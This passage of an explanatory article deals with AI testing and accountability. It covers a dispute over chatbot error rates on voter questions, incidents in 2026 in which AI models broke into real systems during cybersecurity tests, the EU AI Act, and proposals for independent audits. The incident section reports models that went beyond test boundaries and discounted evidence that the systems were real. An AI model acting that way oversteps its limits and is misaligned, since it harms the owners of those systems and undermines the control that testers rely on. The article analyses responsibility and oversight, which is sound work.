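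Claude would be wrong 33.5% of the time in the developer interface and 27.5% on the website. The 95% interval for the 6-point difference, calculated from the paired results, is about 0.5 to 11.5 points. Anthropic would be right that the interface affected the error rate, and the nonprofit would be right that ordinary users also got many wrong answers.

The size of the test also matters. If it had 50 questions, with 5 answered wrong only in the developer interface and 2 only on the website, the difference would still be 6 points, but the interval would run from about −4 to +16. A tester could honestly call these results comparable because the difference was not statistically significant, even though the website might be much better. To support the word "comparable", the nonprofit would need to say how large a difference its test could have detected.

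If the website's error rate were close to ChatGPT's one in ten, the published figure for Claude would be a poor guide for voters who use the website. The figure would still be relevant to anyone using a voter information service that another company built on the developer interface. The nonprofit is responsible for stating which interface each figure describes. Anthropic is responsible for the answers on its own website and for telling other companies which safeguards they have to add themselves.

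### When the test does the harm

A wrong score can mislead people, and in 2026 some tests also damaged systems that belonged to others. The Hugging Face incident happened during OpenAI's internal testing, so OpenAI was responsible for both the model and the test environment. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed further incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of tests run by two outside partners. OpenAI attributed these to the test configurations and controls, combined with the models' growing abilities. It noted that some hacking tests deliberately lower safeguards to measure what a model can do.

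Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

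A model's name does not settle who was responsible, because the developer may not have set up the test. Responsibility divides roughly by what each party controls:

- Whoever configures the test is responsible for containment, which includes checking that the environment is really closed off and stopping the test if it isn't.
- The developer is responsible for how the model behaves, and for warning testers about known tendencies and lowered safeguards.
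- Whoever commissions the test is responsible for choosing a competent tester and agreeing in advance who will inform anyone affected.

OpenAI was all three in the Hugging Face case, but in the partners' tests they were at least two organisations, and each could be tempted to point to the other's mistake.

Anthropic's four cases had two causes, and neither excuses the other: the test environment was not properly closed, and the models were not careful enough. A closed environment would have prevented even a reckless model from doing harm outside it. A more careful model might have done no harm even in the faulty environment, since there was evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic found that the models had discounted this evidence, and it judged their behaviour misaligned.

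The incidents are therefore also test results, and in one way unusually good ones, because they show how the models behaved in real surroundings. But nobody planned them as a measurement. Four break-ins could mean a high rate of reckless behaviour if the faulty setup affected ten runs, or a low one if it affected ten thousand. A useful incident report would include how many comparable runs ended with the model noticing that something was wrong and stopping.

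### What the law adds

All the agreements described so far are voluntary, so a company can end them or offer less than it promised. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the power to demand answers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

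The EU's code of practice sets out how developers can meet their duties under the Act. It asks for valid and reproducible tests. Charnock and colleagues note that companies that have signed it must also have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Embedded assessments are hard to reproduce because their evidence often can't be shared outside the company. One solution is for the company to keep a full record so that the Commission, or another evaluator with similar access, could repeat the work.

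By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers doubt that the law covers these tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, which would not mean it had found wrongdoing.

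The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so a company could argue that the exemption is meant for security tests of unreleased models. However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the break-ins affected the real world.

The companies can reply that the Act uses "testing in real-world conditions" for planned trials of a system outside a laboratory or simulation, and these tests were supposed to be simulations. Whether the exemption applies may also depend on whether each model was already on the market at the time. If the exemption does cover accidental break-ins, the Commission's power would be weakest when developers run their riskiest tests. If it doesn't, developers might avoid some tests that would reveal dangerous abilities before release.

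American states have begun to legislate too. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with it. Such an audit can establish that a company followed its safety plan, but the plan may still be poor.

### Proposals for outside checks

A single outside body could reduce disputes by running the same tests on every company's models. NIST's AITE programme already does something similar for developers who volunteer. A single tester would stop companies from choosing the most flattering setup, and could have asked all seven chatbots the voting questions in the same way.

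If a single organisation ran standard tests for every developer, a fault in its harness would distort every score, and there would be no independent result to reveal the error. Developers would also train towards the tests if they learned enough about them. A government runner could come under political pressure over what it publishes, and a private one would need a funder. Standard tests also wouldn't replace embedded evaluators, since much of the risk comes from how a company monitors and uses its models internally.

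The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has proposed auditing whole companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and auditors at that level rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, they could rule out any significant company deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and say the top two are not yet feasible.

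They also want auditors to be accredited, with an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. People moving between companies and auditors, in either direction, would face waiting periods, and standard contracts would stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. These rules address several of Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1. But few people have the expertise to do this work, and many of them have worked for the leading developers, so strict waiting periods would leave fewer people available as demand grows.

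Audits also take up staff time and put trade secrets at risk. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts, vetting and supervised access to limit these problems. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could turn into a box-ticking exercise. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. This might happen if a certificate reassured customers even though the audit had not examined the harms that affect them most.

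Other proposals would protect people who find flaws but have no agreement with the company. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said it was unclear whom to tell about a flaw in a model's API, because the flaw also affects every company that builds on that API. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council pointed out that legal protection for security research may not cover tests for bias or harmful content. Speakers called for "safe harbours", promises or laws that protect researchers who test in good faith.

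Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a reporting system for AI flaws that includes a process for settling disagreements. It could handle disputes like the one over voting advice if both sides agreed to hand over their records. The system would need staff who could rerun tests, and someone would have to pay them without gaining influence over the result.

A legal safe harbour that covered every tester could leave a company with no one to claim compensation from if a badly contained agent damaged its systems. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only auditors who follow established good practice. In hacking tests, a tester who had not checked that the environment was cut off from the internet could lose that protection.
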